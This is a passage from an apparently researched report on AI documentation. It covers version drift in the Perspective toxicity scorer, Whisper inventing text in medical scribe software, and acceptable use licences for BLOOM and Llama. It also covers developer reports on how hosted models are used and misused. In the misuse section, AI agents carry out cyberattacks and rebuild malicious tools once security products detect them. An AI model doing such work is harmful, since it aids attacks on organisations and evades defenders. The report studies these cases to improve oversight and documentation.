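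Pozzobon and colleagues found the effect even over a few months. In April 2023, when HELM was about half a year old, they rescored text from its 37 language models. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place even though its answers were exactly the same. The models with the least toxic output hardly moved, so a developer choosing among the top few would have lost little by relying on the old scores.

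Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcing changes but told users that it could not announce every update. In a more detailed 2019 card, Jigsaw could have warned that scores would change and told researchers to record the date of each one, though it could not have described a model from 2023. A better solution is to number every version and let users keep calling an old one. Similarly, contributors to a widely used open-source program for testing language models give a task a new version number whenever a change would make new results incomparable with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's current moderation service has the same weakness as Perspective, since users call the "latest" model and OpenAI may change which model that is.

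After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old text, so Hartmann and colleagues saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They recorded the time of each request because users cannot see which version of the model produced a score.

### What a writer could have foreseen in 2018

Some later uses were already visible when the card appeared. Fortune described a chart of toxic comments by time of day as something developers might build. Jigsaw's 2019 slides include "visual trends", meaning tools for understanding conversations at scale. Jigsaw's *Research* page offers machine-made labels for about 95 million Wikipedia comments to support large-scale analysis. The website of Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, gives supporting research as one reason for opening early access. The card's writers could therefore have listed the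 measurement of online debate as a use and explained its limits.

Grading language models was much harder to foresee, and it would be unfair to blame the card's writers for leaving out a field that barely existed. In 2018 few people used a language model to write anything, so there was little reason to ask how often one produced abusive text. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and GPT-3 and RealToxicityPrompts in 2020. Even when HELM appeared in 2022, its creators estimated that earlier evaluations had covered only 17.9% of its core tests, according to Pozzobon and colleagues.

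But they could have helped its researchers without predicting it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the makers of a measuring tool should state what it measures, under what conditions, and where that stops applying. For the 2018 model, such a statement could have been quite short:

- The score estimates whether a reader would find a short English comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or likely to drive someone out of a discussion.
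- The training comments came from sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and raters saw each comment on its own.
- The scores assume that half of all comments are toxic.
- The published test used template sentences. It did not cover machine-written text, political speeches or the reliability of very low scores.
- Scores may change when Jigsaw retrains the model.

This statement mentions no uses, but it would have helped with most of the unlisted ones. A political scientist could see that incivility in Congress was a different subject. Anyone grading a language model would know to check the scorer on machine-written text, and might question what "leaving a discussion" means for text that isn't part of one. Anyone setting a filter at 0.05 would know to examine some low-scoring text first. It is also easier to write than a list of uses, because every fact in it comes from the developer's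 own work.

Much of this information was already public, though not all in one place. The card included the definition of toxicity, the sources of the training comments and the limits of the test, while Jigsaw explained the balanced dataset in separate technical notes. Gehman and colleagues cited the card and discussed the scorer's known biases. They also judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written texts and 80% of the machine-written ones, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They knew they were using the scorer on a new kind of text, measured how much agreement fell and used it anyway, which was defensible because they couldn't read everything by hand.

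A better model card would probably not have stopped them. It would have been more useful to the people who later adopted their benchmark without repeating the check. Even for those people, the effect might have been modest, since researchers kept using Perspective after its biases were well known. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that critics can list so many of Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so closed competitors may be worse.

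A statement of what a model measures also cannot replace a list of excluded uses. Suppose an employer scores every message its staff send and dismisses the rudest people. The scores might be accurate, and nothing in the statement would rule this out. It would still break the card's rule against judging individuals, which is based on privacy and fairness rather than on what the model can detect.

Jigsaw also didn't have to rely on foresight for long, because it hosted the model and researchers had to apply for access. By late 2020, a published benchmark had cited Perspective's model card and used the model to grade language models. Jigsaw needed only to read the paper to add a few lines about that use. Yet the later summary in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* still suggests only giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators and letting readers filter what they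 see.

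## The speech recogniser used in hospitals despite its warnings

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, an open-weight model that turns speech into text. OpenAI warned in the model card that Whisper sometimes writes words nobody said, a flaw that later caused alarm, and advised against using it where mistakes could do serious damage. Companies still built it into software that writes up medical appointments.

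### What OpenAI warned about

The Hugging Face card for a later version, OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3*, combines text from the original card with additions by Hugging Face staff. It has a section on "evaluated use" instead of intended use, where OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users but says developers may also find Whisper useful, especially for English. OpenAI also concedes that nobody can restrict a released model to its intended uses.

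OpenAI warns that the model's output may include text nobody spoke, and suggests that this happens because the model predicts likely next words while it transcribes. It reports strong results in only about ten languages, lower accuracy in languages with little training data, and accuracy that varies between accents and dialects. It advises against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", and strongly recommends that users test it in their own setting before deploying it.

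OpenAI's card contains far more than most on Hugging Face, but it gives no rate for invented text, doesn't link it to pauses in speech and doesn't mention medicine. The advice about high-risk domains is also ambiguous. The next doctor may prescribe on the basis of a note from an earlier appointment, yet a vendor could argue that writing the note is not a decision-making context, because the doctor makes the decisions.

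OpenAI was more encouraging in its launch announcement, where it hoped that developers would add voice interfaces to "a much wider set of applications". The warning about unspoken words was also public, because the technology site The Decoder reported it when the model came out.

### Seven million appointments

An Associated Press investigation by Burke and Schellmann (2024), *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, made the medical use widely known. It centred on Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla's AI scribe listens to an appointment, transcribes it and drafts the medical note. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using it, and Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

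Nabla had fine-tuned Whisper on medical language. Its tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla replied that it knew Whisper could invent text and was addressing the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but said this requirement could change.

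The reporters did not describe any patient harmed by an invented sentence, and noted that confidentiality makes the effects on patients hard to know. Most of their evidence on error rates came from outside medicine. For instance, a researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

### How often Whisper invents text

The article also drew on a more systematic study, *Careless Whisper* by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024). Schellmann co-wrote both, so they are not independent. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about a sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper in April and May 2023.

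Invented text often changes from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed each clip twice and looked for clips whose transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand. In one clip, a person says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript continues with softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash.

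The team confirmed invented passages in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses anything the model invented identically both times. The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful. Some contained violence, some contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and some contained phrases typical of a video presenter or a web address.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group. Silence seems to explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and invented text was more likely in clips with a larger share of silence. So the model may be least reliable for some of the patients hospitals see most, such as those who have had a stroke.

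The 1.4% rate is per clip, and the clips averaged only 10 seconds. A 15-minute appointment is as long as about 90 clips. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invented passage would be 1 − 0.986⁹⁰, or about 72%. This shows how the study's figure can be consistent with invented text in eight in ten transcripts of public meetings. It is not an estimate for Nabla, which had altered the model.

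The researchers found no comparable invented text from six rival systems, but they reported this comparison only for the 187 clips on which Whisper had failed. If a rival had the same 1.4% failure rate but failed on unrelated clips, it would be expected to produce only two or three cases among the 187, so a zero for one system is weak evidence that it fails less often than Whisper. Six such rivals would be expected to produce about 16 cases, so the combined result is more convincing.

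These rates are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. Later researchers have mostly tested the downloadable large-v3 version on audio with no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites one such test by Barański and colleagues. Two more appear in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026).

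| Study | Audio | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | 13,140 interview clips, tested in 2023 | 1.4% |
| Barański and colleagues (2025) | Audio without speech | 40.3% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Audio without speech | 86.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room noise | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of other voice-free sounds | 89.9% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |

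A clip without speech is a much harder test than an interview, so the higher figures don't mean that Whisper has become worse. Zolkepli's figures include only outputs that contain words. If outputs with just a stray full stop also count, the rate is 100% for all three kinds of audio.

Zolkepli also shows why a developer who tests the model on clean recordings could underestimate how often it invents text. The model failed on 54.7% of clips in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with plenty of background noise. It failed on only 0.41% of clips in GigaSpeech, which comes from podcasts and YouTube, because the makers of GigaSpeech had cut the recordings down to the parts with speech.

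Other recognisers now have the problem that Koenecke and colleagues believed in 2024 was specific to OpenAI. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise clips. Whisper remains popular. The Associated Press reported 4.2 million downloads of one version in a month in 2024, and Zolkepli puts large-v3 at about 4.6 million downloads a month.

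### Nabla's defence

Two days after the investigation appeared, Nabla (2024) explained why it considered its use of Whisper safe. It had spent three years and $5 million on its own version, trained on 7,000 hours of hand-annotated medical appointments. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, Raison and Humeau describe running the 187 clips from "Careless Whisper" through this version. Reviewers found no invented text, and the company concluded that Whisper's weaknesses could not be used to judge its product.

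The result supports Nabla, but less strongly than it seems. OpenAI's update had already fixed all but 12 of those clips, and none of them came from a medical appointment. There is better evidence that adaptation can work in general. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting text invented over non-speech audio by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Zolkepli's best version produced words on only 2.4% of the silent clips.

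Adapting the model can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version that another developer had tuned for Malay, partly by training it on audio without speech. It wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases in the audio, against 69.8% for large-v3. Omitting an allergy from a medical note can matter as much as inventing one, and Nabla's published test covered only inventions.

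Nabla's second safeguard is a language model that checks each fact in the draft note against the transcript and the patient's background. This should catch mistakes made while summarising. It is less useful against text the speech recogniser made up, because that text is already in the transcript. If the recogniser adds "she's allergic to penicillin" and the note repeats it, the claim will match the transcript, so the check can catch it only if the patient's background contradicts it.

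That leaves the clinician to check each note. Nabla argues that clinicians do this soon after the visit, with the same memory they would rely on to write the note themselves. But clinicians can also forget details when they write their own notes. *Beating Burnout* (Tucker, Engle and colleagues, 2024), a report from Children's Hospital Los Angeles on its use of Nabla, quotes a doctor who says the most tiring part of writing notes comes at the end of the day, "when you can't recall a specific detail".

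Some errors are also hard to notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* gives the example of "upper right canine" turning into "upper left canine", which reads naturally and could lead a dentist to the wrong tooth. Nabla's listing on Google's Chrome store advertises that clinicians edit only 5% of its notes. So few edits could mean that the notes are very good or that clinicians barely check them.

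Nabla's position on the missing audio is more persuasive. The company says that storing recordings of every appointment by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that clinicians told it so. Clinicians can keep a recording of a particular visit if the patient consents and the clinician's employer allows it. Few patients would want a company to hold recordings of all their appointments, even though a recording is the surest way to check what someone said.

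Nabla also says that nobody reported invented text as a significant issue in 9 million appointments. A randomised trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), gives this claim some independent support. It assigned 238 doctors to Nabla, a Microsoft scribe or neither, starting nine days after the Associated Press story. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Doctors using either scribe reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event. The errors were mostly omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

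Both the company's record and the trial's accuracy ratings depend on doctors noticing mistakes. Results may also differ between products and clinics. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes another outpatient trial, in which 47% of the staff surveyed reported invented content, including medications and drug allergies that nobody had discussed.

### From the card to the patient

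Nabla clearly knew of the warning, since it cited Whisper's limitations as its reason for training its own version. Other vendors may see a weaker warning. The summary in *openai-whisper-large*, an entry in Microsoft's catalogue of models for its cloud customers, advises that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI recommends against using it in such domains.

OpenAI also has less control over the downloadable model than over its hosted service. In *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*, OpenAI told Healthcare IT News that its policies prohibit some high-stakes uses of the hosted service. A company that downloads Whisper gets only the advice in the card. Zolkepli adds that the licence lets a business put the model into a commercial product without asking permission.

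The warning most likely disappeared at the next step, from vendor to hospital. Tucker and colleagues describe demonstrations, office hours and in-person help for the 31 doctors in the Los Angeles pilot. They list three difficulties: doctors had to copy and paste notes into the hospital's records, some disliked the writing style, and the scribe struggled when families mixed English and Spanish. They mention neither Whisper nor invented text, even though they updated the report in January 2025, three months after the Associated Press named the hospital. They do say that notes still need review. So the instruction to check seems to have reached the hospital without the reason for it, although the hospital may have known more than it published.

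Buyers can also learn of a product's problems and still choose it. Before Ontario recommended 20 AI scribes to its doctors in 2024, evaluators tested them on simulated appointments. Nine invented information, 12 recorded the wrong drug and 17 missed important details about mental health, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The Auditor General of Ontario found in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) that 11 vendors of the approved scribes had supplied no outside audit report or security certification.

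Toronto consultant Will Falk replied that these were old systems and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". But CP24 (2026) reported that Ontario had not required clinicians to confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended building such a step into the software.

Patients sometimes catch errors that everyone else has missed. In *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026), Stanciuc reports a warning from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog. One patient was led to believe they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". England's health service uses 27 different scribes, and the report doesn't link this error to Whisper. Still, the case shows that catching an error can depend on a patient who has never seen a model card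 and may not know what the note should say.

### Did the documentation work?

On one reading, OpenAI's model card worked as intended. OpenAI's staff identified the flaw, told developers to test for it and advised against risky uses. Nabla took the flaw seriously enough to spend millions on it. Model cards are written for developers, and OpenAI could not have trained every doctor who would use a product based on Whisper. Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the health sector, similarly cautions in *Hacking Healthcare* (2024) against assuming that Nabla's product has all of Whisper's faults, because models like Whisper are designed for others to build on.

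The opposite reading is that a warning has failed if it never reaches the person at risk. That is too much to expect of the model card alone, but it fits how Nabla and others justify using the software. They rely on the clinician to catch its errors, so the clinician needs to know what to look for. "Please review this note" is a much weaker warning than "this software can add sentences nobody said, especially around pauses, and they will sound natural".

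The first reading therefore fits the step from OpenAI to Nabla well, but fits the later steps poorly. Once researchers had identified the role of pauses, OpenAI could have helped by including a sentence like that for vendors to pass on. Vendors would still have had to use it, and a busy doctor might have ignored it.

A warning attached to a specific sentence in the transcript might work better. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* (2026) proposes using disagreements between speech recognisers to decide which passages a person should check. Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in a similar way, by comparing two runs of the same model. But the method would miss mistakes that the recognisers share, and Zolkepli points out that several newer recognisers were trained on transcripts generated by Whisper.

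## Misuse of open-weight and hosted language models

OpenAI could only advise people who downloaded Whisper against risky uses. Other developers forbid such uses in an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers make the policy binding by including it in a hosted model's terms of service or a downloadable model's licence. If someone breaks the rules on a hosted model, the developer can limit their requests or close their account, but it can't do either to someone who runs the model on their own computer.

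### From model card to licence

BLOOM, a language model that the research collaboration BigScience released in July 2022, shows how a warning can become a condition of a licence. In the model card, BigScience (2022) distinguishes out-of-scope uses from misuse. Out-of-scope uses include any use in medicine, law, politics or finance, and scoring people for jobs, education or credit, because the model's output may look factual but be wrong. Misuse means deliberate harm, such as spam, disinformation, harassment or surveillance without consent. BigScience calls its list incomplete and refers readers to an attachment to the licence.

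That attachment bans 13 uses. In the preamble, BigScience says it based some of the bans on the model cards. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives two reasons for restricting a use: the model's technical limits, and ethical or legal concerns.

The lists in the card and the licence don't match exactly. The card's exclusion of biomedical uses became, in the licence, a ban on giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. The card lists finance and spam, but the licence doesn't name them. Neither list mentions military use, so under the licence a lawful military project that broke none of the 13 bans would be an unlisted use. The card is also unclear in places. For example, it gives summarisation as an example of downstream use, yet puts "creating reliable summaries" out of scope.

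Under the BigScience licence, anyone who shares BLOOM or a model derived from it, including one trained on BLOOM's output, must include the licence's bans in their own legal agreement, give recipients a copy of the licence and require their users to comply. These terms address a problem that arose with Whisper, whose warning seems to have been lost between the software vendor and the hospital.

It is less clear who could enforce the bans once others have modified the model and passed it on. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of a closely related licence, gives a hypothetical case in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger. The critic asks whether the victim or BigScience could sue, and whether the company would have to, and answers, "I don't know." BigScience also reserves the right to restrict use remotely,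 but that right is of little use against a copy on someone else's machine.

### Meta's ban on military use

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes the model's acceptable use policy part of the licence. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans military uses, espionage, weapon development and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. It also requires licensees to tell end users about known dangers of their AI systems. A similar term in Whisper's licence would have required vendors to tell hospitals that the model can invent text.

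In November 2024, the Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to China's military had built a model on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, had described the work in a paper that June. They had further trained a version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue to produce ChatBIT, which was meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The team hoped to try it later in command decision-making. In another paper, two researchers at a Chinese aircraft maker described using Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

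Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little extra data could have added much. She may be right, since the researchers didn't explain how they had measured performance or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters couldn't confirm what it could do. But Meta offered no remedy, though it had foreseen this misuse and explicitly banned it. The case became public only because the researchers published their work, and an army that kept quiet could have used the model the same way without outsiders knowing.

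That same month, Meta made Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses, similar to those ChatBIT's makers intended. Meta soon extended access to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

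Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) still prohibits military use in general terms and doesn't mention the exceptions. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and others to ask about prohibited uses and promises to consider requests case by case. The ban now depends on who the user is as well as what they do. Someone who read only the policy would conclude that NATO was violating it.

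The ban also contains no information about how well Llama performs military tasks. That gap mattered less when Meta prohibited all military use. An allied officer permitted to plan operations with Llama needs to know how often its advice is wrong, just as a doctor using Whisper needs to know how often its transcripts are wrong. Clegg and Kaplan both assign responsibility for lawful and ethical use to the countries using Llama, and neither announcement includes test results for military tasks.

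Still, the ban probably had some effect. Companies such as Lockheed Martin have lawyers and reputations to protect, and Meta would hardly have needed to announce permission if its American partners had been ignoring the policy. The FAQ also helps cautious businesses by clarifying that a company that operates a city's electricity grid may not use Llama to manage the grid but may use it for unrelated work.

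### The argument over permissive licences

Most popular open-weight models come with no acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues found one for 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face (21.2%). By contrast, 307 models (61.4%) had a permissive licence, which allows almost anyone to use, change and redistribute the model. The most common were Apache 2.0 (223 models) and MIT (63).

Chae and colleagues left Alibaba's published usage policy for its Qwen models out of the 21.2% figure because neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would raise the share to about 40%. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because a policy that users never see is unlikely to guide or bind them.

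If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate policy against surveillance on its website, Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence will often override the policy. Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly forbid extra restrictions, but it grants broad rights to use and modify the model, and its complete list of conditions for passing the model on doesn't include avoiding surveillance. Users also don't have to agree to anything before relying on the licence, and American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that users had no proper notice of.

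A developer could write the ban into the licence, but the licence would no longer be open source by the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against fields of activity. Chae and colleagues therefore propose a revised Apache licence with a use policy attached. They also suggest that people should have to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and that sites such as Hugging Face should remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

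They acknowledge a legal problem with their proposal. Open-source licences rely on copyright, which protects human authorship, and a model's trained parameters may not qualify. If they don't, any licence that relies on copyright alone is weak, whether permissive or restrictive. The revised licence would also cover other rights, which may help, but no court has settled the question.

There is also a good case for leaving permissive licences as they are, because bans mainly constrain people who intend to obey them. Meta's bans didn't stop ChatBIT. Bans can also obstruct useful work. BLOOM's ban on interpreting medical results extends to derived models, so a hospital that adapted BLOOM for that purpose and proved the new version safe would still break the licence. A technical weakness is therefore a poor reason for a permanent ban if later developers can fix it.

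Broadly worded licence terms also cause trouble. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to write text "in any context" without stating that a machine wrote it. Read literally, this covers a shopkeeper who uses BLOOM to draft a leaflet. One reader expressed "a serious concern" about the clause in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a page that a BigScience member opened for comments.

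Standard permissive licences are easier to combine than licences with custom lists of banned uses. Some of DeepSeek's smaller models carry an MIT licence but are also subject to the terms of the models they derive from, so a company using them has to check both. Each developer that writes its own list of bans adds more terms to check. Licences such as the GPL require derived works to keep the same terms and forbid any further restrictions.

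It isn't obvious that private companies should decide which uses are acceptable. According to Chae and colleagues, Klyman thinks such restrictions are justified only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct they restrict is wrong. Meta's military policy isn't very predictable, since an army can't tell from the written rules whether Meta would make an exception for it.

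A developer who releases a model under a permissive licence can still list unsuitable uses on the model card, and laws against fraud and harassment still apply. For tasks the model does badly, a clear warning may work nearly as well as a ban, because most users want correct answers. A ban is more useful against deliberate harm, provided that someone, such as a cloud company or a model repository, can enforce it. This favours a short list of prohibitions on widely condemned conduct, with weaknesses in medicine or law described on the card. But nobody has shown that either warnings or bans reduce misuse, and Chae and colleagues list measuring this as future work.

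### What developers of hosted models can see

Developers of hosted models can enforce their bans, but they haven't always explained how. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports on ten leading developers studied in 2023, some of which also released open-weight models. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

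Anthropic and OpenAI now publish two kinds of evidence about how people use their models. The first is the usage study, which covers ordinary use. For its January 2026 report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) removed identifying details from transcripts, had its language model, Claude, answer fixed questions about each one, such as whether the conversation was for work, education or personal purposes, and then added up the answers. OpenAI similarly explains in *How people are using ChatGPT* that automated tools sorted the messages and its researchers did not read them. That study sampled about 1.5 million messages and found that the share unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*.

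These studies have become more frequent. Anthropic sampled conversations from a single week in February for a March 2026 report, but by June it was sampling them every day, which revealed patterns that one week could easily miss. Personal use of its chat and office tools rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m.

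A writer who imagined Claude mainly as an office assistant would have missed much of this. The figures also show that simply placing medicine and finance out of scope, as BigScience did for BLOOM, is not enough, because people ask a general-purpose assistant about them anyway. Its documentation needs to explain how well it answers such questions and when it tends to fail. The developer can use the usage data to choose realistic test questions, including ones from a tired person with nobody else to ask.

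Usage studies have large gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude increasingly carries out long tasks by itself. Topic labels also don't record what users did afterwards, so the same label could cover a conversation about chest pain that sent someone to hospital in time and one that persuaded them to stay at home.

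A random sample of messages can miss rare uses entirely. If one message in a million belonged to a serious attack, a sample of 1.5 million would contain 1.5 such messages on average and would have about a 22% chance of containing none. Any that did appear would be hidden in a broad category such as programming. Finding misuse requires a separate search for suspicious accounts.

### Comparing misuse with the lists

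Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is.

Anthropic sorts the cases into seven areas. The lists for BLOOM and Llama 2 concern different models, but both predate the report by at least two years, so they are a rough test of what developers could foresee.

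| Misuse that Anthropic found | BLOOM's card and licence | Llama 2's policy and licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Not named | Malware and other malicious code |
| Influence operations | Disinformation and influence operations | Disinformation and fake online engagement |
| Surveillance | Surveillance without consent | Espionage, and collecting sensitive personal data without the required consent |
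| Scams and fraud | Impersonation, and false information meant to harm | Fraud |
| Biological misuse | Not named | Illegal weapons in general |
| Conventional weapons development | Not named | Military uses and weapon development |
| Distillation (training another model on a model's output) | Allowed if the licence's bans carry over | Banned |

Meta had covered all seven areas, at least in general terms. BigScience hadn't named cyberattacks or weapons, although it classed any intentional harm as misuse in its model card and banned anything illegal in its licence. BLOOM's limited ability may explain the omission, since the model solved only 15.5% of the problems in a Python programming test on its first attempt. A sensible list of misuses can become outdated as models improve.

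Developers also disagree about whether distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is misuse. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Meta dropped its own ban on the practice with Llama 3.1 and now asks only for attribution. Distillation can hurt a developer's business without harming anyone else, so a hospital or school reading a risk section has less reason to care about it than about fraud.

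The lists are much less informative about how misuse happens. In most of the cyber operations Anthropic describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One espionage group had agents monitor whether security products detected its tools and rebuild any that were detected. Individuals ran campaigns that Anthropic believes would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

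A ban on malicious code already covers all these misuses, so more foresight would have added little to the policy. It would have added more to the risk section of a model card, where developers following the 2019 template state how likely and how severe a harm is. Those assessments can change quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used largely autonomous attacks. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated.

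OpenAI's reports show less dramatic changes. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers using ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs that the writer isn't a native speaker. Almost every list of prohibited uses includes fraud, but this detail could help a bank that might otherwise keep telling its customers to look out for clumsy English.

### Can observation replace foresight?

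Developers who can observe how people use a hosted model have somewhat less need to predict its ordinary uses. If a developer learns after release that people ask the model for medical advice, it can test the model on such questions and update the model card. Early users may have received some bad answers, but the developer can still help later users.

The approach works less well for serious misuse, because the first victims have already suffered by the time the developer responds. The espionage group in Anthropic's report had targeted more than 20 organisations. In another case, an attacker used an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others for about three weeks. Those requests may have looked to the AI provider like a paying customer's. One criminal group was stealing data in bulk within hours of first entering a company's systems, so a developer that noticed the next day would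 have been too late to prevent the theft.

Developers can also report only the misuse they detect. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class. It points to safeguards that greatly limit Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but it could also be that people misusing these models hid it better. The report gives no estimate of how much misuse Anthropic misses.

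Even perfect detection on one service would miss the parts of an operation that take place elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. A developer may see only a request to translate a harmless-looking paragraph. If one of the other models is open-weight, its developer may see none of the activity.

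Meta says in its FAQ that once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta can't see what they enter or what the model produces unless they share it. Kaplan presents this as an advantage for governments, which can adapt Llama to secret data without sending that data to an AI company. The same privacy protects military planning by hostile armies as well as allies. Meta can still learn how Llama is used from published papers, violations reported to the address it provides, and its own products that use Llama, such as Meta AI. These sources are unlikely to reveal someone who wants to hide their use of the model.

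Observation also requires some foresight. Automated tools sort conversations into categories that people have chosen, and investigators have to decide which activity is suspicious. An acceptable use policy gives them a starting point and, as Klyman notes, authorises the developer to act against users who break it. Even on a hosted model, misuse that nobody has thought of may therefore go unnoticed or be sorted into a harmless category.

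Developers could make better use of what they learn about misuse by publishing it regularly. Anthropic issued misuse reports in March, August and November 2025, but the next came ten months later. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, call for AI companies to report on a predictable schedule, with standard topics and consistent methods. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on such reporting, and Allison-Hope has it as a client. Their argument is still sound, because without consistent methods a reader can't tell whether surveillance cases have become more common or Anthropic has looked harder for them.

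Regular reports of the misuse found on hosted services would be especially valuable to developers of open-weight models, who can't collect this evidence themselves. They could test whether their model would help with the same kinds of misuse, then put the results in the model card or change the model. They would have to do this before publishing the parameters, because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

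## Trials of AI help in listing a model's uses and harms

A developer has to think about a model's uses before publishing its parameters, and a language model can list many possibilities with little effort. Several research teams have tested whether such lists are any good. *ExploreGen* is the closest fit for reusable models, because it starts from a technology and lists what people might do with it. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) built it on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and tried it on facial recognition and analysis.

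### From 46 domains to 138 uses

Without guidance, a language model tends to list the best-known uses, so the researchers gave GPT-4 46 domains to cover. They took 40 of these, including education, border control and social media, from the EU AI Act. The other six, such as hobbies and smart homes, came from a discussion among eight members of their research group about what affects their own lives.

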